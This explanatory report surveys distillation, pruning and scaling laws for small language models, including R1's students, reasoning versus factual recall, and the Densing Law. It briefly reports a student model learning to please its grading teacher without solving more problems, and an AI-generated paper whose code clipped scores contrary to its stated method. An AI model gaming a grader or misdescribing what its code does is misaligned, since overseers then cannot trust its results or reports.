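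Busbridge and colleagues also found that a student could have a lower loss than its teacher when it was larger than the teacher and had seen a limited number of tokens. With more tokens, the student's loss rose again towards the teacher's because the student was also learning to copy the teacher's faults. The fitted equation cannot represent a student that beats its teacher because it only adds positive terms to the teacher's loss.

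A student can outperform its teacher because some of the teacher's errors come from the particular text it was trained on and its random starting weights. These errors have little pattern, so a student that learns the teacher's general tendencies can avoid copying many of them. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) analyzes a simplified learning problem and proves that when such errors dominate, a suitable student can always improve on its teacher's scaling law.

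A teacher can help even when it has no advantage over the student. Lu and Liu trained a teacher with the same size and amount of data as the student, changing only the random seed. Distilling from this teacher lowered the student's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by 1.0% on the kind of text it had trained on and by 3.5% on other text. Some of the benefit of distillation therefore doesn't depend on a large teacher, which weakens the claim that a large model is a necessary step.

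### Does a teacher lower the loss floor?

The best possible model of a given size is the same with or without a teacher, but ordinary training might not reach it, and a teacher might get the student closer.

Busbridge and colleagues tested this by letting the number of tokens go to infinity in both of their fitted laws. For students of 100 million to 100 billion parameters, the lowest loss reachable with the best possible teacher matched the lowest loss reachable without one. For the 198-million-parameter student, both are 2.38. With any other teacher, the student's lowest reachable loss was higher. The two laws have separate constants, so their equations don't force this agreement, and it is evidence that a teacher only gets the student to the same loss sooner.

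No run used unlimited data, and 512 billion tokens is about 3,600 per parameter for the smallest model in the study but only about 41 for the largest. The longest runs repeated some of their text. A 1% error could also hide a small difference between the floors.

The study's scope is a more important limitation. Most of the models scored close to chance on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, so the results cannot show whether learning from a teacher raises the limit on how well a small model can reason. The team also did not test training on text generated by a teacher. It expects its broad findings to apply to that method too but says it cannot be sure.

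For forecasters, the study narrows the claim that a small model trained from scratch shows only a lower bound on what a model of its size can do. When the training text is the same and performance is measured by loss, the bound is loose for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter but fairly tight for a heavily overtrained one, as most small models now are.

### Distillation when text is scarce

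A distilled small model reaches a given loss sooner than one trained from scratch. This is merely a convenience when more text is available, because the model trained from scratch can catch up by training on it. Without more text, that model never reaches the same loss.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. Repeating the text too often, or making the model too large, led to overfitting. They fixed this with up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, a form of regularization that pulls the parameters towards zero during training. The best model with 300 million parameters then reached a loss of 3.57. Extrapolating from larger models, they estimated that even an infinitely large one trained on the same text would reach only 3.43.

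An ensemble did better, reaching a loss of 3.32 by averaging the outputs of eight 300-million-parameter models trained from different random starting points. One proposed explanation is that each model learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the text.

The ensemble has 2.4 billion parameters in total, so it takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. A new 300-million-parameter student, trained on a mixture of the original text and text generated by the ensemble, reached a loss of 3.36. With an eighth of the ensemble's parameters, the student kept 83% of its advantage over the best single model. The student's loss was also lower than the estimated loss of an infinitely large single model.

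| Model trained on the 200 million tokens | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 300 million | 3.57 |
| Infinitely large single model (estimate) | unlimited | 3.43 |
| Student of one 300-million-parameter model | 300 million | about 3.43 |
| Student of the ensemble | 300 million | 3.36 |
| Ensemble of eight | 2.4 billion | 3.32 |

This is strong evidence that ordinary training can understate what a model of a given size can do. The comparison is fairer than in the digit experiment by Hinton and colleagues, because the researchers had carefully tuned the regularization of the model trained without a teacher. The experiment gives less support to starting from a large model, because no single network in it was larger than the student, and a student taught by just one model of its own size got more than half of the benefit.

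The experiments are small. Kim and colleagues tested the ensembles on up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated that the data savings would continue at larger token counts, but they report the distillation result for 200 million tokens. The method also suits only a developer with spare compute, since it requires training eight models and generating text with all of them.

### Pruning a large model, then distilling it

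The students so far started from random parameters, but NVIDIA's Minitron method starts from the teacher's own. It ranks the parts of the teacher by how strongly they respond to sample text, removes the least important ones, and trains what is left to match the teacher's probabilities. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) introduced the method and used it to cut a model with 15 billion parameters down to 8 billion and to 4 billion. The paper recommends retraining on the teacher's probabilities alone, without the actual next tokens.

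*Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applied the Minitron method to a Polish model, reports that Minitron needed less than 3% of the original training data and scored up to 16% higher on MMLU than models of the same size trained from scratch. The 3% excludes the data used to train the original model, whose parameters the smaller one inherits. The method is therefore efficient for a company that needs the large model anyway or wants several sizes, which is also the condition in the Apple study.

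NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes using a descendant of this method to cut a much larger model from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion. The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its subnetworks, or "experts", for each token, and the cuts reduced the number and width of these experts. A small network learned how much to remove from each layer while the shrinking model learned to match the original. After 120 billion tokens of distillation, the average score on nine benchmarks had fallen from 57.6 to 54.7, a loss of about 5%.

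NVIDIA then shrank the model from 148 to 22 gigabytes by storing the experts at about 2 bits per parameter, and used distillation again to recover some of the lost accuracy. The company reports that a larger network at fewer bits did better than a smaller one at more bits. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found for RoBERTa. The accuracy of their models collapsed at 4 bits, so NVIDIA's result also extends the finding to lower precision.

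The newest version, in *AutoCompress* (Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2026), starts with memory and speed targets for the finished model, then searches for a design that meets them. It can shrink some layers more than others. Parameter count is a poor guide to memory and speed. Two of the paper's designs had the same number of parameters, but the narrower and deeper one took 35% longer to respond.

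The team compared it with a version of Minitron that had the same targets and retraining. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was higher than Minitron's by 6.6 percentage points on a gaming card with very tight limits, 2.4 on a larger card and 0.6 on a data-center chip. Since the retraining was the same, the advantage came from the choice of what to keep. However, neither of the two 2026 papers trained a model of the final size from scratch, so their results show that pruning has improved but not how much better it is than ordinary training.

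### On-policy distillation of reasoning

The Apple law covers loss on web text. *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a law for mathematical reasoning, using five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each teacher was first trained on 14,800 problems by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. It then graded a student's solutions to the same problems. The study covered all 25 teacher-student pairs and measured accuracy on 6,300 other problems.

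Accuracy rose steadily at first, then leveled off or fell. Where it fell, the teacher's grades were still improving, so the student had learned to please the teacher without solving more problems. For the peak accuracy, G, the team obtained

1 − G = 0.97 · N_S^(−0.30) · N_T^(0.27) · (1 − G_T)^0.95

where G_T is the teacher's own accuracy and the sizes are in billions of parameters. If the teacher is larger than the student, the formula treats it as if it were the student's size. For example, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters solved 39.8% of the problems. For a 7-billion-parameter student, the formula predicts 72.3% with this teacher, and the student reached 72.7%. When the researchers left out the largest students or teachers and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was less than 0.7 percentage points.

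The exponent of N_T is positive, so of two teachers with equal scores, the larger one produces a worse student. In a test of this, the 7-billion-parameter student reached 73.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher whose training was stopped early, when it scored 66.0%. The same student reached 77.5% with a fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored only 63.6%.

Every student larger than its teacher finished with a higher score than the teacher, but a larger student may already be ahead at the start. The 14-billion-parameter student, for example, began more than 30 points above the smallest teacher.

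The results for small students matter more for reading scaling laws from large models down to small ones, and they are not encouraging. The 0.5-billion-parameter student reached 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter teacher. Reinforcement learning without a teacher had brought a model of the same size to 39.8%. The smallest teacher therefore added one point, while the two larger ones, up to 28 times the student's size, gave worse results than using no teacher. These are single runs on one family of models and one fairly narrow set of problems, but they suggest that when a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning alone can provide most of the benefit of a large teacher.

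On-policy grading also beat training on text the teacher wrote, by 28 points when the smallest teacher taught the largest student and by less than one point when teacher and student were the same size. Bao and colleagues made this comparison only for teachers no larger than their students, so it does not show which method is better for transferring a large model's reasoning to a small one.

The benefit can also depend on how many answers the user samples from the model. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. In some cases the student's gain held up or grew with more attempts, but in others distillation helped with a few attempts and hurt with many. A developer who plans to make up for a model's small size with many attempts should therefore use that number of attempts when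 testing the model and choosing its teacher.

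## Which abilities pass to small models, and which need many parameters?

Small models come much closer to large ones in mathematics than in recalling facts. This pattern appears both in distilled models and in surveys of thousands of public models. But the two abilities are hard to separate because many difficult problems require both.

### How close DeepSeek-R1's students came

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used R1 to generate 800,000 training examples and then fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on them. These student models had no reinforcement learning of their own.

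The table compares R1 with its four Qwen students. AIME is a contest for strong high-school students, MATH-500 has easier contest problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four answer options, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
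| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

From the 32-billion to the 7-billion student, the score falls by 1.5 points on MATH-500, 13 on GPQA Diamond, 17 on AIME and 20 on LiveCodeBench. Much of this unevenness comes from how hard the tests are. MATH-500 is too easy to separate strong models by their scores, but the smallest student still got six times as many problems wrong as R1 (16.1% against 2.7%). On GPQA Diamond, guessing alone gives 25%. The largest student kept 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest kept 19%.

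The smallest student shows most clearly that a model can be strong in mathematics without being equally strong in science or coding. It beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much more general OpenAI model, by 28.9% to 9.3% on AIME and by 83.9% to 74.6% on MATH-500. It lost to GPT-4o by 33.8% to 49.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, and by 16.9% to 32.9% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. However, this student started from a version of Qwen that specialized in mathematics, so its results do not show how much R1's examples would help a general model of that size.

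Small students can also make up for some of their weakness by making more attempts. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem, the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter students both scored 83.3%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 52.7%. If answers are equally long, 64 from the 7-billion-parameter student take about 14 times as much compute as one from the 32-billion-parameter student.

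DeepSeek also tried to get the same abilities without a teacher, by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. In earlier attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, answers grew longer and more repetitive without meaningful improvement on AIME. Anyone forecasting from those two failures alone would have badly underestimated what a 7-billion-parameter model can do.

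The failures were not universal, though, and the choice of starting model mattered as well as its size. Reinforcement learning brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics to 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version.

### When strong reasoning is hard to learn from

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama student models on teacher models' solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. In the first comparison, both teachers had 32 billion parameters, but one wrote short solutions and the other wrote long ones with much checking and backtracking. In the second, the teachers had 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

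| Student's parameters | Short solutions | Long solutions | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Student models with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short solutions, and larger ones did better with long solutions. The Llama students followed the same pattern. Teacher size mattered less for small students, except for the very smallest, which did better with the smaller teacher.

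Long solutions still helped small students when mixed with short ones. With one part long solutions to four parts short, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics specialist also had much less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size. The researchers suspect that small models struggle partly because they lack knowledge of the subject, so the problem may not be one of reasoning alone.

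In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) later repeated the Qwen experiments and also tested the students before distillation. In most cases, the students had performed better before distillation than after it. The original comparison had therefore mostly ranked teachers by how much they harmed their students. The Qwen models had already learned a great deal of mathematics during their developer's training, and training them on a few thousand solutions in another style could easily disrupt what they had learned.

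The team then looked for conditions in which a developer would want to distill. They chose 15 tasks on which the teachers scored far above the students, such as sorting words and tracking objects that change places. For each teacher, they also used every problem it had solved, whereas the earlier study kept only the problems that both teachers solved. Distillation now helped consistently on 11 tasks with teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, and on 10 tasks with teachers that wrote short and long solutions.

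The smallest students learned more from the weaker teacher on 8 of the 11 tasks, but on only 2 of the 10. When one teacher was much better at a task, its students did as well as the other teacher's or better. Most of that benefit came from the stronger teacher solving more problems, rather than from better explanations. These are mostly single runs with small test sets, so the counts are rough.

Very small students can pick up the style of reasoning without the skill. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on solutions from blended teachers. They made each teacher by mixing the parameters of a reasoning model with those of a model that gives short answers, using three such pairs and six proportions. In 41 of the 54 combinations of student, pair and proportion, the student was worse at mathematics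 after training than before.

Students of the reasoning models wrote long monologues full of words such as "wait" and often ran out of space before finishing. The researchers found a small part of the change to the students' parameters that was associated with this behavior. When they removed that part, the number of such words fell by at least 90%, and the students wrote mostly short, complete solutions. But none of the researchers' edits raised average accuracy above that of the untrained student.

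On-policy distillation avoids some of these problems because the student learns from its own attempts, but it also seems to help the smallest models less. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports that students of 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters all became more accurate on single attempts. When each student's most common answer across several attempts was scored, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 79.2% for the 4-billion student but stayed at about 40% for the 0.6-billion student. This suggests that the smallest student became more consistent on problems it could already solve but learned to solve few new ones. The two smaller students also became less likely to mark a final answer clearly.

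None of this contradicts the R1 results. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, while Kim, Jung and their co-authors trained only a small set of added parameters on at most about 2,300 problems. Failure after so little training is weak evidence of what a model could learn. The results at around half a billion parameters are a bigger problem for reading scaling laws downward, because several methods have brought little improvement at that size, including the same-family distillation that Bao and colleagues studied.

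### Small versions of commercial models

Companies often sell a small version of a model alongside the full one. These pairs are useful evidence because the developer has a strong incentive to make the small version good, but companies rarely publish the models' sizes.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the full models. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks, often those that require a lot of factual recall. The article doubts that a distilled model could keep its teacher's broad set of abilities at a hundredth of the size.

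The article also shows that the estimated benefit of distillation depends heavily on the test. The Qwen models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinarily trained models to reach their GPQA scores, and orders of magnitude less to reach their MATH scores. Anyone who used the MATH figure as a general measure of distillation would expect far too much from small models in other subjects.

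Epoch AI's benchmark scores for two other OpenAI models show a similar split. The smaller o4-mini came out in April 2025, four months after the full o1.

| Test | o1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 95% | 98% |
| Practice AIME problems | 73% | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 77% | 80% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 41% | 20% |

The newer model was slightly ahead in science and mathematics but answered only half as many factual questions. Part of its lead in reasoning comes from being newer, so the table does not measure the effect of size alone. It does show that one kind of ability can improve without the other.

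*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares a large model, Pro, with a smaller one, Flash. At its longest reasoning setting, Flash beat the previous best open-weight model in code and mathematics but was far behind Pro on tests of knowledge. DeepSeek had expected this gap because a model with more parameters can retain more of its training data. According to DeepSeek's own description, as summarized in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), Flash can approach Pro's reasoning if it is allowed to reason for longer, but it remains behind on some knowledge-heavy tasks and on complex agent tasks.

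*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives SimpleQA Verified scores for the base models, before any training in reasoning. Flash scored 30.1%, Pro scored 55.2%, and the updated Flash, which DeepSeek trained on more diverse data, scored 42.3%. The update therefore closed almost half of the gap between Flash and Pro. For this to be evidence that a model can hold more facts at the same size, the two Flash models must have the same total number of parameters.

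Google's Gemma 4 family makes the division between reasoning and knowledge seem less clear. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) explains that E4B and 26B-A4B both use about 4 billion parameters per token, but 26B-A4B is a mixture of experts with 26 billion in total. They take about the same compute to run, so comparing them shows roughly what the additional stored parameters contribute. The scores come from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), which compiled them from other sources.

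| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 69.4% | 58.6% | 73.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 82.6% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, which uses all its parameters | 85.2% | 84.3% | 93.0% |

The larger model scored 18 points higher on MATH-500 and 13 points higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. If additional parameters only stored facts, they should have helped least with mathematics. The two models may also differ in their training, so the table cannot isolate the effect of parameters, but it fits poorly with the idea that reasoning needs hardly any parameters.

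### The best score a given size can reach

A comparison between two models depends on how well each was trained. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how high a model can realistically score at a given scale. The researchers used about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and tested roughly 2,400 more.

The single best model at each scale might owe its score to luck or to leaked test questions. The team therefore estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed, which they call the capability boundary. They described it with an S-shaped curve:

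q(C) = y₀ + L · σ(a + b · log₁₀ C)

Here C is the compute used to train the base model, y₀ is the score at very low compute, and y₀ + L is the curve's upper limit. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The fit weights a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until about 2% of the models lie above it.

The researchers fitted boundaries to older models and checked them on newer ones. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models above the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. On the hardest MATH problems, newer models kept exceeding the boundary.

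They then fitted a version that used parameter count instead of compute and let the boundary move over time. The table shows the estimated boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters at the earliest and latest dates in the data.

| Test | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models have nearly caught up with large ones in mathematics, while knowledge still depends on size. Their other results partly support this. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so fine-tuning added little. They were far below it on MATH, and developers could greatly improve a model's mathematics without changing its size.

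But in the fitted formula, size had a larger effect on MATH than on MMLU-Pro at the latest date (0.76 against 0.47 on the same logarithmic scale), so these results are not evidence that size matters less for mathematics. A model with 13 billion parameters already scores near the top of MATH, which leaves a larger model little to gain. A harder mathematics test could show a large gap again, as AIME did for R1's students.

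Such a model can also score above 0.52 when it reasons in writing before answering. With written reasoning, Gemma 3 12B scores 60.6% on MMLU-Pro and the smaller Gemma 4 E4B scores 69.4%. The leaderboard tests MMLU-Pro without written reasoning, taking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, but lets the model write out a solution on MATH. So some of the apparent gap between mathematics and knowledge comes from how the leaderboard runs the tests.

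A small model with a high score may still have taken a lot of compute to train. Among newly released models, the team found that the MATH boundary had risen mainly for those with high training compute and hardly at all for those with little. A 13-billion-parameter model can be in the high-compute group if its developer overtrained it.

### Why facts take up space

Factual recall is the clearest example of an ability that requires a minimum model size. A model can add two numbers it has never seen together, but it has to store the date a particular bridge opened because it cannot deduce it.

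Information theory measures how much space this takes. If a founding year could be any of 500 years, and nothing else narrows it down, storing it takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits. A model can save space where there are regularities, for example by learning that most universities in a country are young, but the remaining uncertainty takes up bits however the model learned the fact. This gives a minimum size:

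parameters ≥ (number of facts × bits per fact) / (bits stored per parameter)

Researchers have estimated the last quantity by training models on data whose information content they knew. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) cites two such estimates. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on artificial facts and found that they store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. John Morris and colleagues obtained about 3.6 bits per parameter with a method that separates memorizing from learning general patterns.

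At these rates, storing a billion founding years would take 4.5 billion or 2.5 billion parameters, respectively. A model with 8 billion parameters could store 16 to 29 billion bits, far below the theoretical maximum of 128 billion, and it needs some of its storage for language and reasoning. Li cites a third estimate, by Lu and colleagues in 2024, that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

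A teacher model can help a student model learn facts faster or select which facts to store, but it cannot reduce the number of bits those facts take up. A small model may still store every fact that a particular user needs.

### Testing models with obscure facts

Li reversed the inference and estimated a model's size from its factual knowledge. The test has 1,400 questions, split evenly across seven levels of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of an institution or place. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one real piece of their work. Li tried to leave out anything a model could derive by rule.

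The first version of the paper, from April 2026, fitted a straight line to the scores of 89 open-weight models, with size on a logarithmic scale. It reported an R² of 0.917, so the line accounted for about 92% of the variation in scores. A model ten times larger scored about 15 points higher. The paper also used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores, and estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters.

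The relation results partly from how Li chose the questions. Li used a series of models of increasing size to set the level of each question, and dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This selection favors questions on which larger models do better. It is well established that larger models know more obscure facts, but the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

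In May 2026, two outside researchers re-ran the analysis and found two faults that greatly affected the estimates. First, the scoring deducted points for wrong answers, so a model could score below zero on a hard level, but the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models guess more often, so this raised their scores the most and made the fitted line too flat. As a result, a high score implied far too large a model. Second, 131 of the questions, about 9%, were ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers, often because two researchers shared a name.

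Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The corrected method was not clearly more accurate for models of known size. The corrections changed the estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has just over 1 trillion parameters, from 3.1 trillion to 0.68 trillion, and the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, from 424 billion to 760 billion.

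Size estimates of this kind are sensitive to small changes in score because the scale is logarithmic. On the original line, a 5-point change in a model's score changes its estimated size by a factor of 2.2. The largest closed models also score higher than almost all the models used to fit the line, so their estimates depend on extrapolation.

The author accepted the criticisms, explaining that an AI agent and Claude Code had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review. Estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and the set of models used. The author agreed that the method cannot yet reliably estimate the size of closed models and that the paper should have reported a range. The revised version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* no longer deducts points for wrong answers. It covers 93 models, with an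 R² of 0.910, and gives each closed model a size range that extends about a factor of three above and below the estimate.

The comparison over time held up much better, and it matters more for whether scaling laws should be read from large models down to small ones. By one estimate, the model size needed for a given score on common benchmarks halves about every three and a half months. Li calculated that if this applied to obscure facts, scores at a fixed size should rise by 1.29 points a month, or 31 points in two years. The measured rise across 100 open-weight models was 0.13 points a month, or about 3 points in two years, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The outside researchers got similar results when they compared models only within the same company or family, and when they changed the scoring.

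Open-weight models of a fixed size have become much better at reasoning tests but recall about as many obscure facts as before. This is consistent with a limit on storage but doesn't prove one, because developers have had little reason to teach small models the publications of obscure computer scientists. Small models might recall more of them if developers had tried.

Li also found that a mixture-of-experts model's total number of parameters predicts its knowledge better than the number it uses per token, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This difference is less striking than it looks because most of the models use a similar number per token. Still, it suggests that a mixture of experts can store a lot of knowledge while needing little compute to run, as long as all its parameters fit in memory.

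### Facts that models store but cannot recall

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and had it supply the missing name or date, or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the text. Two of these reversed the fact, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

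Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11 to 12% when they could reason first. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that these and similar models had stored but could not recall directly. It helped with only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not stored.

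The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. As the models grew, they stored more, and poor recall caused a larger share of their remaining errors. Lack of storage is therefore still the main problem for very small models, though it is now a minor one for frontier models on this test.

The gap between storage and recall comes partly from how they are defined. A model counts as storing a fact if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. The surrounding text can also make a fact easier to guess. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts, so the result does not mean that frontier models have stored nearly everything.

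Even so, these results make factual scores a less reliable measure of model size. A closed model could score higher on Li's questions without having more parameters, because it recalls more of what it has stored. Small models' scores also understate what they have stored. Better training in recall could raise those scores at a fixed size, but only for facts the model has stored. A 1-billion-parameter model that has not stored 85% of the facts would gain little.

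### Can a small model reason and look up the rest?

If reasoning takes fewer parameters than storing facts, a developer could build a small model that reasons well and looks facts up. Building such a model, often called a "cognitive core", is a more practical version of Karpathy's bet. Sean Goedecke describes the appeal in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*. A phone finding the most important email in an inbox should not need to run through parameters that store the order of the kings of England. Using a short search summary takes far less compute than running a model large enough to know the facts already, and a model with 3 billion parameters or fewer could run all day on the phone.

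The results in mathematics support this idea, since R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o on AIME despite storing far less factual knowledge. A comparison of R1 with the earlier model V3 also supports it. Both have the same base model and number of parameters, but R1's further training raised the score on AIME, which tests mathematical reasoning, from 39.2% to 79.8%, and the score on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, only from 24.9% to 30.1%.

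Goedecke is nevertheless skeptical. People learn a technique from concrete examples and can apply it more widely only after practice, and the same may be true of models. If a model's reasoning draws on the many examples it remembers, removing them would damage its reasoning. Li, Yue and their co-authors found that models specialized in mathematics learn more from long solutions, which suggests that a model does need some knowledge of a subject before it can learn to reason about it. However, a specialized model can have that knowledge and still be small.

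Goedecke also objects that good abstractions may themselves need parameters. Research at Anthropic found that a question about dogs activates mainly a pattern for "dog" in a small model, while a large model also has recognizable patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" or "pet". If good reasoning depends on such ideas, a search engine cannot supply them, because the model uses them to interpret what it finds. In planted-task experiments by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, only the larger models learned the rule for modular addition, which supports this objection.

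Looking things up is also a skill. The model has to detect that it lacks information, choose a useful search, and judge whether the result is reliable, often over many steps. DeepSeek's Flash is weaker than Pro on both knowledge and complex agent tasks of this kind. A person or model unfamiliar with a concept may also fail to search for it. Calderon and colleagues add that knowledge held in the parameters is faster to use and easier to combine across subjects than retrieved text.

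Goedecke also doubts that people would settle for such a model. Small models now outperform GPT-3.5, which people once thought would be transformative if it ran on a phone, but most users still prefer large models because their answers are much better. This is an argument about demand, and a small model could still be good enough to sort email.

A direct test would give a small and a large model the same search tool and the same hard science questions. If search nearly closed the gap between their scores, the small model had mostly been missing facts. If a large gap remained after both models had found the relevant pages, the small model would lack something that search cannot provide. GPQA Diamond would suit this test because its questions require both knowledge and reasoning, and R1's smallest student scored only 9 points above guessing on it.

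## How fast do small models catch up with the frontier, and why?

On common benchmarks, the best models that fit on a gaming computer have trailed the frontier by about a year or less. Estimates of catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the model size or compute needed for a given score, range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, partly because they hold different things fixed.

### Catch-up by size: the Densing Law

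Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability open-weight models get from each parameter. They defined a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model.

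To find the effective size, the researchers trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They fitted a formula with a size penalty and a data penalty to these models' losses on worked answers to the test questions. Most of the reference models scored no better than guessing, so the researchers used larger models from the same developer to fit an S-shaped curve linking loss to test score. They could then convert any model's score to a loss, and calculate how large a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to be to reach that loss.

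The first version of the paper applied the method to 29 base models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 in 2024. Density doubled about every 3.3 months along a line through the record-holding models. The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, density grew about 11-fold a year, or 170-fold over the whole period.

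### Objections to the density measure

The reference model always trains on 1 trillion tokens, but many newer models train on 15 trillion or more. The reference model needs extra parameters to make up for its shorter training, which raises the newer model's density. The table shows how large this effect is under the Chinchilla formula with the re-fitted constants. The three models in it all trained on 15 trillion tokens, with the same kind of text and methods as the reference model.

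| Actual parameters | Parameters of an equally good reference model | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 9 billion | 2.2 |
| 8 billion | 23 billion | 2.9 |
| 70 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |

These models have no better data or design than the reference model. Their densities exceed 1 only because they trained for longer, so density partly measures overtraining. Density also rises steeply with size among these models, although Xiao and colleagues started from the hypothesis that fully trained models of different sizes have the same density if they are made the same way. Xiao and colleagues fitted their own constants, so their formula would give different exact numbers. But in both formulas, density is undefined for a good enough model, because no reference model trained on only 1 trillion tokens could match it.

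The method also extrapolates far beyond its reference models. The largest of them was trained on about 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the amount assumed in the definition, and was much smaller than most of the models it was used to evaluate.

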